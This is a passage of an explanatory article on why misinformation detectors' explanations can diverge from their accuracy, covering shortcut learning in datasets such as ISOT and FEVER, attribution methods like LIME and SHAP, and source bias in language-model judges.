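# Why a misinformation detector's explanation and its accuracy can diverge

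## What does a misinformation detector explain, and in what ways can the explanation be wrong?

A misinformation detector is a computer system that labels an article, a post or a single claim as true or false, or as reliable or unreliable. This label is called its verdict. Developers usually rate a detector by its accuracy, the share of its verdicts that match the labels people have already given to a test set. Many detectors also attach an explanation, which may be a few words highlighted in colour, a link to a source, or a paragraph of reasons.

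A reader can take a detector's written explanation as an account of how the detector reached its verdict, or as an argument that the verdict is right. The two can differ widely. For example, the explanation may give excellent reasons to doubt a claim that the detector actually rejected because of its exclamation marks.

### What detectors take as input

Some detectors use only the text of an article, so they can run before anyone has shared it. *Fake News Theories* (Cao, Metzger and Zafarani, 2026) calls these systems content-based. They learn from labelled examples which words, habits of style or emotional tones go with each label, and then look for the same patterns in a new article. But the truth of a claim generally depends on evidence outside the text, as *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) points out.

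Other detectors search the web for that evidence. They turn the claim into a query, collect pages and compare them with the claim. The search can introduce errors. According to *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026), the query may omit a specific keyword, and the retrieved pages may contain enough noise to make the verdict wrong.

Propagation-based detectors use data on how an item spreads: who reshared it, how quickly, and how those accounts are connected. Related systems also use the comments people write underneath. All of this data must come from the platform, and it is thin or missing when an item has only just appeared. *Ahead of the Spread* (2026) aims to solve this problem by simulating the sharing.

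A detector built on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, can use whatever its operator gives it, including the claim, retrieved pages, comments and instructions. It also draws on whatever its parameters retain from training, which nobody can list. *Reasoning through Evolution* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models often do poorly as detectors when they receive few labelled examples or none. *Ahead of the Spread* describes a related difficulty, in which a model gives reasons from several angles but struggles to select among them and combine them into a decision. Both points come from earlier studies of older models, and current models may perform differently, but the second still matters here because a model can give good reasons without reaching a good verdict.

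A detector's input limits what an accurate explanation of its verdict can cite. Suppose a text-only classifier labels a claim about a vaccine as misinformation, and the explanation shown with the verdict cites a health agency's statement. The classifier never received that statement, so the statement cannot have influenced the verdict. Comparing the explanation with the input is a weaker check for a language model, because the statement may have been in its training data.

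### Forms of explanation

A highlight marks a word, a sentence or a piece of evidence as important to the verdict. Most highlights are based on attributions. An attribution is a number that represents how much one part of the input contributed to the detector's score. The interface colours the parts with the largest numbers.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from Copenhagen, gives the example of a fact-check about the Rodney King riots. Word highlights might fall on "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A reader learns which words mattered, but very little about how they relate to each other. Sun therefore also describes highlights that link phrases from different parts of the input, such as "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County".

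Cited evidence is a passage or link that the system shows next to its verdict. A reader can seldom tell whether the cited page influenced the verdict or is just a page on the same subject that the system found afterwards.

A written explanation gives the reason for a verdict in ordinary sentences, and a language model now usually writes it. Sun sorts these systems by the order in which they produce the verdict and the explanation. Some reach the verdict first, then generate an explanation from the input and the verdict. Others write the explanation first and derive the verdict from it, and a third group produces both within one model. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, resembles the explanation-first order. The order matters because an explanation written after the verdict cannot have caused it, though it may still describe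 the cause correctly. An explanation written before the verdict could have influenced it, but the order alone does not prove that it did.

### A detector whose reasons are fully known

A wrong explanation is hard to recognise for most detectors because nobody knows the right one. An invented detector avoids this problem if it is small enough to work out by hand. The one used here checks a text for four words and adds up a score, starting from a fixed bias of +0.2. A positive score means "fake".

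| Word | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| "Reuters" | −3.0 |
| "said" | −0.8 |
| "shocking" | +1.2 |
| "cure" | +0.9 |

A text that contains all four words scores 0.2 − 3.0 − 0.8 + 1.2 + 0.9 = −1.5. The logistic function turns the score into a probability:

probability of "fake" = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of −1.5 gives an 18% probability of "fake", so the detector labels the text "real" with a probability of 82%. Removing the word "Reuters" raises the score to +1.5, and the detector then labels the text "fake" with a probability of 82%, although the claims in it haven't changed.

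Verma uses the same arithmetic on a larger scale, with up to 50,000 words and word pairs, each with its own weight. The heavy weight on "Reuters" is also realistic, since the agency's name appears in nearly all the real articles and almost none of the fake ones in the corpus that Verma audited.

If the interface marks only "said", the highlight is accurate, because "said" did push the score towards "real", but it would still mislead a reader. Reported speech is normal in careful journalism, so the reader may well conclude that the detector sensibly rewards articles that attribute their statements. That reader would expect the verdict to depend on "said", but without the word the score is −0.7 and the text is still "real" at 67%. The reader would also expect a text containing "said" to pass, but this one fails once "Reuters" is removed, whether or not "said" remains. The highlight omits "Reuters",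 which supplies 3.0 of the 3.8 points on the "real" side.

### How attention, gradients, LIME and SHAP produce highlights

A neural network with millions of parameters has no such table. The effect of one word on its output depends on the other words, so methods for producing highlights have to estimate what the table would have shown. Sun describes several families of these methods.

An attention layer inside the network represents each word as a list of numbers and summarises the text as a weighted average of those lists. The weights in this average, called attention weights, are positive and add up to one, so they are easy to display as shades of colour. A dark shade means that the word had a large weight in the average, but it doesn't show whether the word pushed the verdict towards "fake" or "real".

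Gradient methods measure how sensitive the score is to very small changes in the numbers that represent each word. The more sensitive the score is to a word, the larger that word's attribution. Some versions add up the gradients along a path from an empty text to the real one, because the sensitivity at a single point can be unrepresentative.

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", works without looking inside the detector. It makes many copies of the text with different words missing, runs the detector on every copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The linear model's weights become the highlights. They describe how the detector behaves around this one text and may be wrong about another.

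SHAP ("Shapley additive explanations") uses a rule from game theory for dividing a prize among players who won it together. A word's attribution is the average change in the score when that word is added, taken over all the combinations of other words it could join. If a detector adds 2 points only when "shocking" and "cure" occur together, deleting either word lowers the score by 2 points, so testing each deletion separately would credit the pair with 4. The Shapley rule gives each word 1 point, because its partner is already present half the time. The exact calculation soon becomes impractical, since twenty words have more than a million combinations, so programs commonly use a sample or a shortcut formula.

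The choice of explanation method hardly matters for the invented detector. Its words' contributions add up, so a gradient with respect to a word's presence, LIME's fit to the score, and the Shapley value with absence as the baseline all give the numbers in the table. The detector has no equivalent of attention. Larger detectors are not this simple, and the methods can disagree on them.

### Two early explainable detectors

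In 2019, before language models took over much of this work, two research groups published detectors with explanations as a selling point.

In *XFake*, Yang, Pentyala and colleagues (2019) combined three components. The first used attributes of a news item, such as the speaker and the context, and transferred what a neural network had learnt to 80 decision trees that a user could follow. The second applied attention to the words of the statement. The third used eight linguistic measurements, including the proportion of adjectives and whether the text contained a question mark, and measured the importance of each by replacing its value with random noise. They trained the system on political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, half of them true and half false. On the validation set, the three components had accuracies of 67.1%, 67.3% and 53.2% respectively, and the final score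 weighted them at 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28.

In Yang and colleagues' example, XFake gave a statement a 76% probability of being fake and highlighted words such as "invited" and "Russia", neither of which makes a statement false. The linguistic component added that the proportions of proper nouns, adjectives and nouns also pointed to "fake". The highlights describe a component with about a third of the weight in the verdict, and the remarks on grammar come from one that did little better than chance. Yang and colleagues also recruited 147 crowd workers and report that explanations helped them predict what the system would do but took them more time. They give no figures for either effect.

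The other system, *dEFEND* (Shu, Cui and colleagues, 2019), takes in the sentences of an article and the comments Twitter users wrote about it. An attention mechanism relates sentences to comments, and the system ranks both by their attention weights. Its accuracy was 0.904 on 415 articles labelled by PolitiFact and 0.808 on 5,816 from GossipCop, a site that checks celebrity news. It beat all seven rival detectors in the comparison.

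One example in the dEFEND paper is an article claiming that the Obama administration had granted citizenship to 2,500 Iranians. dEFEND's top-ranked comment said that the president has no power to grant citizenship, and it is easy to see why people would like that explanation. The attention weights are less impressive. The top comment had a weight of 0.0160, but a comment that Shu and colleagues consider useful had 0.0086, only slightly more than the 0.0080 for one they call unrelated.

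Shu and colleagues evaluated the explanations by comparing the ranked sentences with the output of ClaimBuster, a tool that scores how much a sentence deserves checking. For the comments, they asked crowd workers to choose between dEFEND's list and a rival system's on 50 fake articles, and dEFEND won 98 of 150 choices. These tests measure whether the selections look relevant. The researchers also ran a version of the detector without the article text, and its accuracy on the PolitiFact articles fell by 6.6%, which suggests that the text as a whole contributed something. None of the experiments established whether the top-ranked comment about citizenship influenced the verdict on that article.

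### Accuracy, plausibility, faithfulness and soundness

Judging such systems requires assessing four separate properties. Accuracy, as defined above, concerns only the verdicts, and it is only as good as the reference labels. For XFake, for example, Yang and colleagues counted PolitiFact's "Half True" as true. The other three properties concern the explanation.

An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it is to a person, and its faithfulness is how well it reflects what actually produced the verdict. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often failed to distinguish the two. They gave the example of a classifier with a second component that writes explanations and is trained on explanations written by people. The component learns to write what a person would have written, so its output is likely to be convincing, but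 nothing guarantees that it matches how the classifier reached its decision. They thought the confusion was dangerous when the stakes are high, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the reasons beside it for the model's own.

An explanation is sound if its reasons are true and support the verdict, whether or not the detector used them. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) quotes a definition by Oana-Maria Camburu that separates soundness from faithfulness by treating correct argumentation for a task as independent of how a given model decides. Suppose an article promises a "shocking cure" for diabetes, and the invented detector labels it "fake" because of those two words. A language model then adds that no clinical trial supports the treatment. If that claim is true, the verdict is right and the explanation is sound. The explanation is still unfaithful,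 because the detector has no access to clinical trials and would pass a calmly worded article about the same treatment that contained the word "Reuters".

The reverse also happens, though people tend to overlook it. If the interface shows the whole table for the text with all four words, with "Reuters" at −3.0 in the darkest colour, the explanation is as faithful as it can be. The detector may also be very accurate on a test set where the agency's name correlates with the label. But the name of a news agency does not make a claim true, and anyone can type it. The explanation shows that the detector never assessed the claims, so a reader who understands it should trust the next verdict less.

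A plausible explanation can also be false. A language model might write that a journal retracted the study behind an article when no retraction took place, and many readers would find that persuasive. If the model's verdict did depend on this false association from its training, the explanation would be faithful but still unsound.

Testing whether explanations help people make better decisions does not measure whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system to show why. It highlights random content words when its verdict is right and random punctuation marks when its verdict is wrong. Users soon trust the highlights that look sensible and distrust the others, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have no connection with how the system reached its verdicts. Asking people to rate an explanation's faithfulness also fails, because anyone who knew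 enough about the model to give a reliable rating would not need the explanation.

An explanation can be faithful without being informative. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) considers systems in which one component selects words from a text and another receives only those words and chooses the label. Many researchers accepted the selected words as faithful by construction. But the first component could determine the label itself and encode it in the selection, choosing words near the beginning of the text for one label and near the end for the other. The user would then see exactly the words that the second component received, but learn nothing about why the text got its label.

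Few explanations are completely faithful or completely unfaithful. An explanation simplifies, so it loses something, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic will nearly always find an input on which it fails. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary with the model, the task and even the individual input. The highlight on "said", for example, marks a word that did affect the score, and it would be a fair account of a text in which "said" was the only one of the four words present. But on the text that also contains "Reuters", it leaves out the word that decided the verdict.

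## How can a detector be accurate without judging whether anything is true?

The word "Reuters", which decided the invented detector's verdict in the previous section, is what researchers call a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on whether the content is true. In shortcut learning, a system learns a rule based on such cues, does well on test items from the same collection, and fails when the cues no longer predict the label. A shortcut that reveals who published a text, such as an agency name or a house style, is a provenance cue.

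Verma divides an article into the content that bears on whether it is true and the publisher's signature, meaning the publisher's style, formatting and editorial habits. If all the real articles in a collection came from one group of publishers and all the fake ones from another, a rule based on the signature and a rule based on the content would give the same verdict on every article. Training rewards only correct verdicts, so it does not favor the content rule, and the signature is usually much easier to learn. A larger model or more articles of the same kind would not solve this. The collection would need articles on which the two rules give different verdicts, such as false stories from a publisher whose other stories are true.

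### An audit of "Fake and Real News"

Verma, an independent researcher, audits ISOT in a single-author preprint from September 2026 and has released the code for it. ISOT is a popular collection of news articles, which the data-sharing website Kaggle hosts as "Fake and Real News". It contains 21,417 real articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. Most of the articles concern US politics in 2016 and 2017. Researchers have reported accuracies above 99% on ISOT for many published detectors.

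Verma gives most results as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the detector's "fake" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of fake articles that the detector catches.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score approaches 1 only when both precision and recall do. The best of Verma's four simple classifiers caught 3,536 fake articles in the test set, missed 44, and wrongly flagged 24 real ones. This gives a precision of 0.9933, a recall of 0.9877 and an F1 of 0.9905.

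Verma then trained a classifier on the collection's subject field, without any of the articles' text, and its F1 was 1.000. The real articles have only the subjects "politicsNews" and "worldnews", and the fake ones have six others, so the subject always determines the label. When a metadata-only check like this succeeds, a high score from a detector that also receives the field doesn't show whether the detector can read.

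A detector that receives only the title and text can still exploit other leaks. The name "Reuters" appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The collection also contains many duplicates, and after an ordinary random split, 19.37% of the test articles appeared word for word in the training set. Verma removed the name and the duplicates and retrained a logistic regression, the kind of model the invented detector imitates. Its F1 fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814.

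The drop is small, even though the word separates the two classes almost perfectly, because the collection has many other cues. Verma ranked the single words by weight and deleted the strongest from the vocabulary. The F1 was still 0.9758 without the top 10 words, 0.9600 without the top 100, and 0.926 without the top 1,000. The first words deleted included "said", "video", "image", "featured" and several days of the week. Reuters reporters attribute statements and name the day, while the fake articles contain text left over from web publishing, such as "featured image" and the credit "Getty". A developer who deletes the agency's name therefore still has a detector that can tell a Reuters report from a web page. Anyone who lists the weights can see this, but a reader who sees only the highlights on one article may not.

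The classifier also learned quickly, reaching an F1 of 0.9334 with 543 training articles, 2% of the full training set. Verma argues that a task requiring real inference would not normally become easy after a few hundred examples. This is suggestive, but some of the remaining words could reflect the articles' subject or even their content. Testing the detector on different material is a more direct check.

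### New topics and a new dataset

In the first of these tests, Verma trained the classifiers on some subjects and tested them on others. The real articles came from "politicsNews" for training and "worldnews" for testing, and Verma divided the fake articles by subject too. The best classifier's F1 fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067. Its precision was 0.70, so three in ten of the articles it labelled fake were real.

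Verma cautions that much of this drop comes from a fall in the share of fake articles, from 46.1% to 11.9%, rather than from a weaker ability to tell fake articles from real ones. A smaller share of fake articles lowers precision by itself. Verma's figures imply that the classifier flagged about 95% of the fake articles and 5.5% of the real ones in the new test. The table applies those two rates to 1,000 articles.

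| Fake articles per 1,000 | Fake articles flagged | Real articles flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 | 113 | 48 | 0.70 |
| 461 | 438 | 30 | 0.94 |

When Verma resampled the real articles to restore the original balance, the F1 rose to 0.943. The threshold, the score above which the classifier labels an article "fake", was also badly placed for the new articles. The best threshold would have given an F1 of 0.889 even without the resampling. Still, the share of real articles that the classifier wrongly flagged had risen roughly tenfold from 0.6% in the original test.

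Average precision measures how well a detector ranks articles, whatever the threshold. The articles are sorted from the highest "fake" score to the lowest. At each fake article, precision is the share of articles down to that point that are fake, and average precision is the mean of these values. If the only two fake articles come first and third, for example, the precisions are 1 and 2/3, and the average is 0.83. On the new subjects average precision fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475, which Verma considers a genuine loss. The exact size of the loss is less certain, because average precision depends somewhat on how many articles are fake. ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on this, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9872. It is the probability that a random fake article gets a higher score than a random real one.

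Verma also trained the classifiers on older articles and tested them on newer ones. Average precision was 0.9964, almost unchanged, presumably because publishers kept their house styles over the period. A test on later articles can therefore look realistic without revealing that a classifier relies on house style.

A stronger model made the problem worse. DistilBERT is a neural network with about 66 million parameters that learns from a large body of text before anyone trains it as a detector. It beat the simple classifiers in the ordinary test, with an F1 of 0.9993, but its F1 fell to 0.2592 on the new subjects because it labelled nearly everything "fake". A better threshold would have raised this to 0.80, so much of the drop was again due to poor calibration. But with the original class balance restored, DistilBERT reached only 0.689, against 0.943 for the simple classifier. Verma trained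 it from five different random starting points, and its average precision was below the simple classifier's every time.

Developers normally choose between versions of a model by testing each one on validation articles set aside from the training material. DistilBERT's validation F1 was 0.9995, so this test would not have alerted developers to a problem.

Finally, Verma tested the models on LIAR, a separate collection of political statements with labels from PolitiFact. The ROC-AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57 for all three models, where 0.5 is chance. None of them was as accurate as a program that always answers "real", which would be right 56.35% of the time. LIAR's statements average 18 words, while the ISOT articles average more than 400, so the models may have failed partly because the texts were so short. Verma acknowledges this and suggests repeating the test with full articles from another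 collection.

### Recognising the publisher

ISOT is an extreme case because all the articles under one label come from a single publisher. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem in NELA, which covers many news sites and gives every article its site's reliability rating. An accurate Daily Mail report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen therefore counts as unreliable, although highly rated sites published very similar reports that day.

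The researchers trained RoBERTa, a neural language model from 2019, on titles and articles. When they divided the articles at random, so that the same sites appeared in training and testing, its accuracy was 96.9%. They then used source-disjoint splits, which put all of a site's articles in either the training set or the test set. Accuracy fell to 80.4% on average, and ranged from below 60% to above 90% over five such splits.

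In their next experiment, they shuffled the reliability labels among the sites, so that each site's label was arbitrary, and went back to dividing the articles at random. RoBERTa could now succeed only by recognising which site an article came from, and its accuracy was 95.0%. Recognising the site would therefore have been enough to produce nearly all of the original model's accuracy, though this does not prove that the model used nothing else.

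A publisher's record of false stories is a good reason to suspect its new ones. But a list of known sites can flag those publishers without a classifier, as Zhou and colleagues point out, so a detector is mainly useful for sites that are not on the list. RoBERTa did best on unfamiliar sites that resembled training sites with the same label, and worse on sites with fewer than 100 articles. A new site set up to spread false stories may well have few articles and an unfamiliar style.

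The way people select articles can create shortcuts too. Zhou and colleagues also examined FakeNewsNet, which takes its labels from PolitiFact and GossipCop, the two sites that supplied dEFEND's labels. They trained a logistic regression on the titles alone, and it was correct about 78% of the time. A more powerful neural model given the whole article reached only 81%. In the logistic regression, the words that counted most strongly towards "unreliable" were "trump", "brad", "pitt", "jenner" and "jennifer". Fact-checkers of celebrity news look at many false stories about famous people, so a famous name can help predict the label even though it doesn't make a story false.

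### Fact-checkers that ignore the evidence

A detector that receives evidence could, in principle, avoid these problems by comparing the claim with the evidence. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether such systems did so. They used FEVER, a dataset in which a system must decide whether passages from Wikipedia support a claim, refute it, or give too little information.

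The language model BERT, trained on the claims alone, still predicted the right label 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. It scored only about 8 points below a leading system that also used the evidence.

The wording of the claims explains much of this. FEVER's annotators produced false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation. In the training data, 83% of the uses of "did not" and 90% of the uses of "yet to" were in refuted claims. BERT had also been trained on Wikipedia, so some of its accuracy might have come from facts it learned there. To check this, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler classifier with random word representations, which contained no knowledge of the world. It still scored 54.1%, compared with 57.3% for the same classifier with ordinary word representations.

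They then built a test that could not be solved from the claim alone. For the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor", with a passage that agrees, they wrote a second claim that he is American and a second passage that agrees with that. Each claim agrees with its own passage and contradicts the other, so every claim and passage appears once with each label, and a system that ignores the evidence can do no better than 50%. Three systems scored between 81% and 86% on the original supported and refuted claims, but between 56% and 59% on the newly written pairs.

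The new passages are often false, which makes the test harder for a system that knows the facts. A low score could mean that the system relied on its own knowledge instead of the passage, or that it relied on phrases such as "did not". In either case, the system did not check the claim against the passage, although a user who saw a Wikipedia passage next to the verdict would assume it had.

Early attempts to correct the bias helped only a little. Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to training claims in which a giveaway phrase appeared with an unexpected label, and BERT's score on the new pairs rose from 58.3% to 61.6%. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) lists a later method that raised BERT's score on the symmetric test from 56.5% to 66.3%.

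However, the evidence did help on FEVER, where RoBERTa scored 61.5% from the claim alone and 88.9% with the evidence, according to *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020). On two other fact-checking datasets, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, it did better without the second sentence that accompanies each claim, but those sentences are not really evidence. All these systems are from 2019 and 2020, and their scores do not carry over to current language models. But anyone can still test a newer system by withholding the evidence and seeing whether its verdicts change.

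### What happens when a cue changes sides

If a detector relies on a cue, reversing the link between the cue and the label should make it give wrong answers. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, did this with 16 datasets. They looked at four features:

- sentiment, which is whether the text is positive or negative in tone;
- style, which is whether it is subjective or neutral;
- topic;
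- perplexity, which is how unexpected the wording is to a language model.

For each feature, the researchers used an existing program to sort the texts into two groups, then chose training items in which the groups matched the labels exactly. With sentiment, for example, all the false items might be negative and all the true ones positive. The test items had the opposite pairing. As a control, the researchers trained the same detector on an equally large random sample and tested it on the same items.

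The table gives some of the results for DeBERTa, a language model that supplied the text representations for a small trained classifier.

| Dataset | Feature | Test items | Accuracy after random training | Accuracy with the link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pheme (Twitter rumours) | Sentiment | 29 | 89.7% | 31.0% |
| Twitter16 (Twitter rumours) | Style | 17 | 88.2% | 41.2% |
| Tianchi (longer articles) | Topic | 57 | 80.7% | 35.1% |
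| GossipCop (celebrity news) | Perplexity | 43 | 79.1% | 25.6% |
| Kaggle2 (longer articles) | Sentiment | 44 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| MultiLingual (short texts) | Style | 27 | 63.0% | 92.6% |
| COCO (COVID-19 conspiracy tweets) | Style | 2 | 50.0% | 100.0% |

The detector's 31% accuracy on Pheme is worse than guessing, so it had learned something about tone that was misleading in the test. It answered 26 of the 29 items correctly after random training, but only 9 with the link reversed. A few items can change such percentages a lot, and the rise on COCO depends on a single tweet. Wan and colleagues also ran each experiment five times and reported the best result, so the individual figures are less representative.

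The increases are harder to explain than the decreases. Wan and colleagues suggest that in some datasets a feature may happen to correlate with the truth. The increases could also be due to chance, since the test sets are small. A stable score does not rule out shortcut learning. The detector that stayed at 100% on Kaggle2 clearly did not need sentiment, but it could have been using another cue.

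In most of the original datasets, true and false items had similar distributions of these features, so sentiment would have predicted the label poorly without the researchers' selection. Their experiment shows that detectors readily learn such a cue when it is available, but not how much detectors trained on the full datasets depend on it. Detectors were also far less accurate when a language model rewrote the texts so that features such as tone matched the labels in training and contradicted them in testing.

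Wan and colleagues also tried to build datasets with as few of these cues as possible. They turned questions with known answers into statements, using the correct answer for half and a plausible wrong one for the rest. The detectors did only slightly better than guessing on these statements. Without access to evidence, a detector would need to know the facts to do well on them. These detectors lacked that knowledge, but their high accuracy on ordinary collections had given little indication of it.

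### Do current language models judge the source?

A general-purpose language model can give a verdict without being trained on a labelled collection of fake news, so it cannot memorise that collection's publishers as RoBERTa did. It may still have learned from its training data to associate certain kinds of writing with unreliability.

Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, asked four models to judge articles from GossipCop using only the text. The study compared how often the models called real entertainment stories fake with how often they did so for real hard news, such as politics and crime. DeepSeek-V3.2's error rate was 10.1 percentage points higher on entertainment, and GPT-5.2's was 8.8 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference.

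The gossipy style of entertainment stories seems to explain little of the two models' false alarms. When Lai had the stories rewritten in the style of hard news, with the main claims unchanged, the verdicts changed only slightly and inconsistently. In a sample of the errors, the models tended to treat claims about private life as impossible to verify, or entertainment journalism as a weaker kind of reporting. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 that it was a fact-checker for entertainment news roughly halved its false alarms, with no detectable drop in the fake stories it caught. The same instruction did little for GPT-5.2.

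The stories in this comparison were real, and a detector that doubts them because of their genre is not assessing what they claim, even if caution about an unsupported story about someone's private life is understandable. The size of the gap depends on how the study sorted the articles into genres. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the four models tested, did the sorting, and two people checked a sample of 400 articles.

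The name of a source can influence a model too. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) gave 12 language models pairs of news stories with the same meaning, attached a different outlet's name to each, and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. If the models had looked only at the content, each outlet would have been chosen about half the time. Several models instead strongly preferred certain outlets, especially the larger models in the group, such as GPT-4.1-Mini and Phi-4. Models with strong preferences tended to favour the same outlets. In tests on real news and shopping data, telling the models to disregard the source was largely ineffective.

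These preferences also depended on how the name was written. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the full name, but in only 53% when given the organisation's X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that somebody could exploit such preferences by imitating a trusted name. The invented detector has much the same weakness, because somebody could exploit it by typing "Reuters" into a text.

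The experiment has limits as evidence about misinformation detectors. Most of the 12 models are small, and the researchers asked about journalistic standards, where an outlet's reputation is arguably relevant. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) came closer to testing how models judge a claim. It asked models how far they agreed with a statement and varied the named author. Without a named author, the models largely agreed with one another. Attributing a statement to a Chinese person lowered agreement with it in every model, most of all in DeepSeek Reasoner. But disagreeing with a statement isn't the same as calling it false, and many disputed statements are matters of opinion.

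These three studies make it likely that names and genres influence some models' verdicts. None of them tested whether changing the outlet's name on a news article changes a model's true-or-false verdict, so they don't establish how often a verdict depends on the name alone.

### Checking for shortcuts before trusting the accuracy

The metadata-only and claim-only checks work in the same way. A developer trains a simple model on a part of the input that should not be enough to determine whether a claim is true, and a high score means that this part predicts the label anyway. The checks are also quick, since Verma's whole set of experiments with simple classifiers took about twelve minutes on one computer. However, they test only the dataset. A successful metadata-only model proves that a shortcut exists, but not that a particular detector uses it.

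A source-disjoint split tests the detector more directly, because the detector cannot benefit from having seen the same publishers in training. This requires knowing who published each article, which ISOT does not record for its fake articles, so Verma divided them by subject instead. Zhou and colleagues found no clear effect of time in their own test, but they recommend separating the dates as well as the sites because a more powerful model might memorise events.

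A detector that does well on unfamiliar publishers could still be relying on a cue that many publishers share, such as sensational wording. Testing it on other datasets can help reveal this, as can writing pairs of items that share the suspected cue but have different correct labels, as Schuster and colleagues did. If outsiders can't inspect a language model's training data, they may be unable to build a test set that excludes every publisher in it. They can still show the model the same article under different publishers' names.

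Better data would make some of these precautions less necessary. Verma suggests collecting articles that a publisher later retracted or corrected, alongside accurate articles from the same publisher. House style would then not predict the label, so a detector would have to find some other difference between the two groups.

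## Why can highlighted words misstate what the detector used?

A developer who suspects a shortcut may look at the detector's highlights first because they are quick to produce and anyone can read them. But highlights are estimates of which words the detector used, and they can mislead even when the software works as intended. Some errors come from how a method calculates or displays its attributions, and others come from the reader, who sees which words are highlighted and has to guess why they mattered.

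### Words missing from the display

In *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026) trained two neural networks on ISOT, the collection that Verma audited. They explained the networks' verdicts with LIME, SHAP and the gradient method integrated gradients. The networks received up to 750 words of each article, but the LIME explanations included at most 20 of them.

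Twenty highlighted words may be enough to explain a verdict that depends on a few strong cues, but they will miss most of the cues if the detector combines hundreds of weak ones. Verma's audit showed that ISOT contains enough weak cues for this to happen.

Suppose an article contains ten sensational words such as "hoax" and "exposed", and each adds 0.10 to a detector's "fake" score. The article also contains 300 ordinary words such as "just" and "we", which each add 0.02 because the fake articles in the training data used them slightly more often. The total is 10 × 0.10 + 300 × 0.02 = 7.0, so the detector labels the article "fake" with a probability of 99.9%. An interface that highlights the ten strongest words shows only a seventh of this total. Without those words, the score would still be 6.0 and the probability 99.8%, but a reader who saw the highlights would conclude that the sensational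 words produced the verdict.

Real detectors may depend more on their strongest words than this invented one does. Siwek and colleagues counted how many top-ranked words they had to remove before a verdict changed. They report an average of about five words for a network that detects short phrases, and about twice as many for one that processes the article word by word.

The networks also received less than a reader would see. Siwek and colleagues cut long articles to 750 words and replaced every word outside the 20,000 most common with the same "unknown word" symbol. If an interface shows the full article, the detector may have ignored an uncoloured passage or never received it. A highlight on a rare surname could also suggest that the detector recognised the person, when any other rare word would have had the same effect.

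A detector's verdict can depend on words that are missing from the text. The invented four-word detector from the first section starts from a bias of +0.2, so it labels a text with none of its four words "fake" with a probability of 55%. The verdict depends on the absence of "Reuters" and "said", but an interface cannot highlight missing words. Many methods will highlight something anyway. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained language models to recognise texts that describe causes and effects. When a text did not, the highlights fell more often on punctuation and on function words such as "the".

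### When either of two cues is enough

Suppose a detector scores an article 1, meaning "fake", if it contains either the photo credit "Getty" or the caption "featured image", and 0 otherwise. Both phrases are text left over from web pages and found in ISOT.

| Cues in the article | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "Getty" only | 1 |
| "featured image" only | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

The simplest way to measure the importance of "Getty" in an article with both cues is to delete it and see how much the score changes. The score stays at 1, so the word's importance is 1 − 1 = 0. Deleting only "featured image" gives the same result. A developer who tested every word this way would conclude that neither cue mattered, although the detector would call the article "real" if both were deleted.

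Shapley values divide the credit differently, by averaging each cue's contribution over the orders in which the cues can be added. If "Getty" is added first, it raises the score from 0 to 1, and "featured image" then adds nothing. If "featured image" is added first, the reverse happens. Each cue therefore gets (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, and together they account for the whole score.

LIME's result depends on how much weight it gives copies close to the original. If it weights all four versions in the table equally, its linear model also gives each cue 0.5. But if each copy missing one cue has half the original's weight, and the copy missing both has a tenth of the original's weight, each cue gets only 0.2.

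The detector is the same in each case, and all of these numbers are calculated correctly. Deletion correctly predicts what will happen if an editor removes only the photo credit. A developer checking whether the detector relies on shortcuts would find the Shapley values more useful, because they show that the web leftovers had an effect.

Shapley values can still hide a shortcut when many cues are interchangeable. If any one of ten such cues is enough to raise the detector's score by 1, and further cues add nothing, each gets a value of just 0.1. If the word "shocking" adds 0.3 on its own, it ranks first, even though the ten cues together contribute 1. A display limited to the top few words might then show "shocking" and little sign of the shortcut.

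One remedy is to score related cues together. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that treats a set of correlated features as a single unit. It would help in this example only if the set matched the cues that the detector treats as interchangeable, and cues that often occur together may not be.

### The dispute over attention weights

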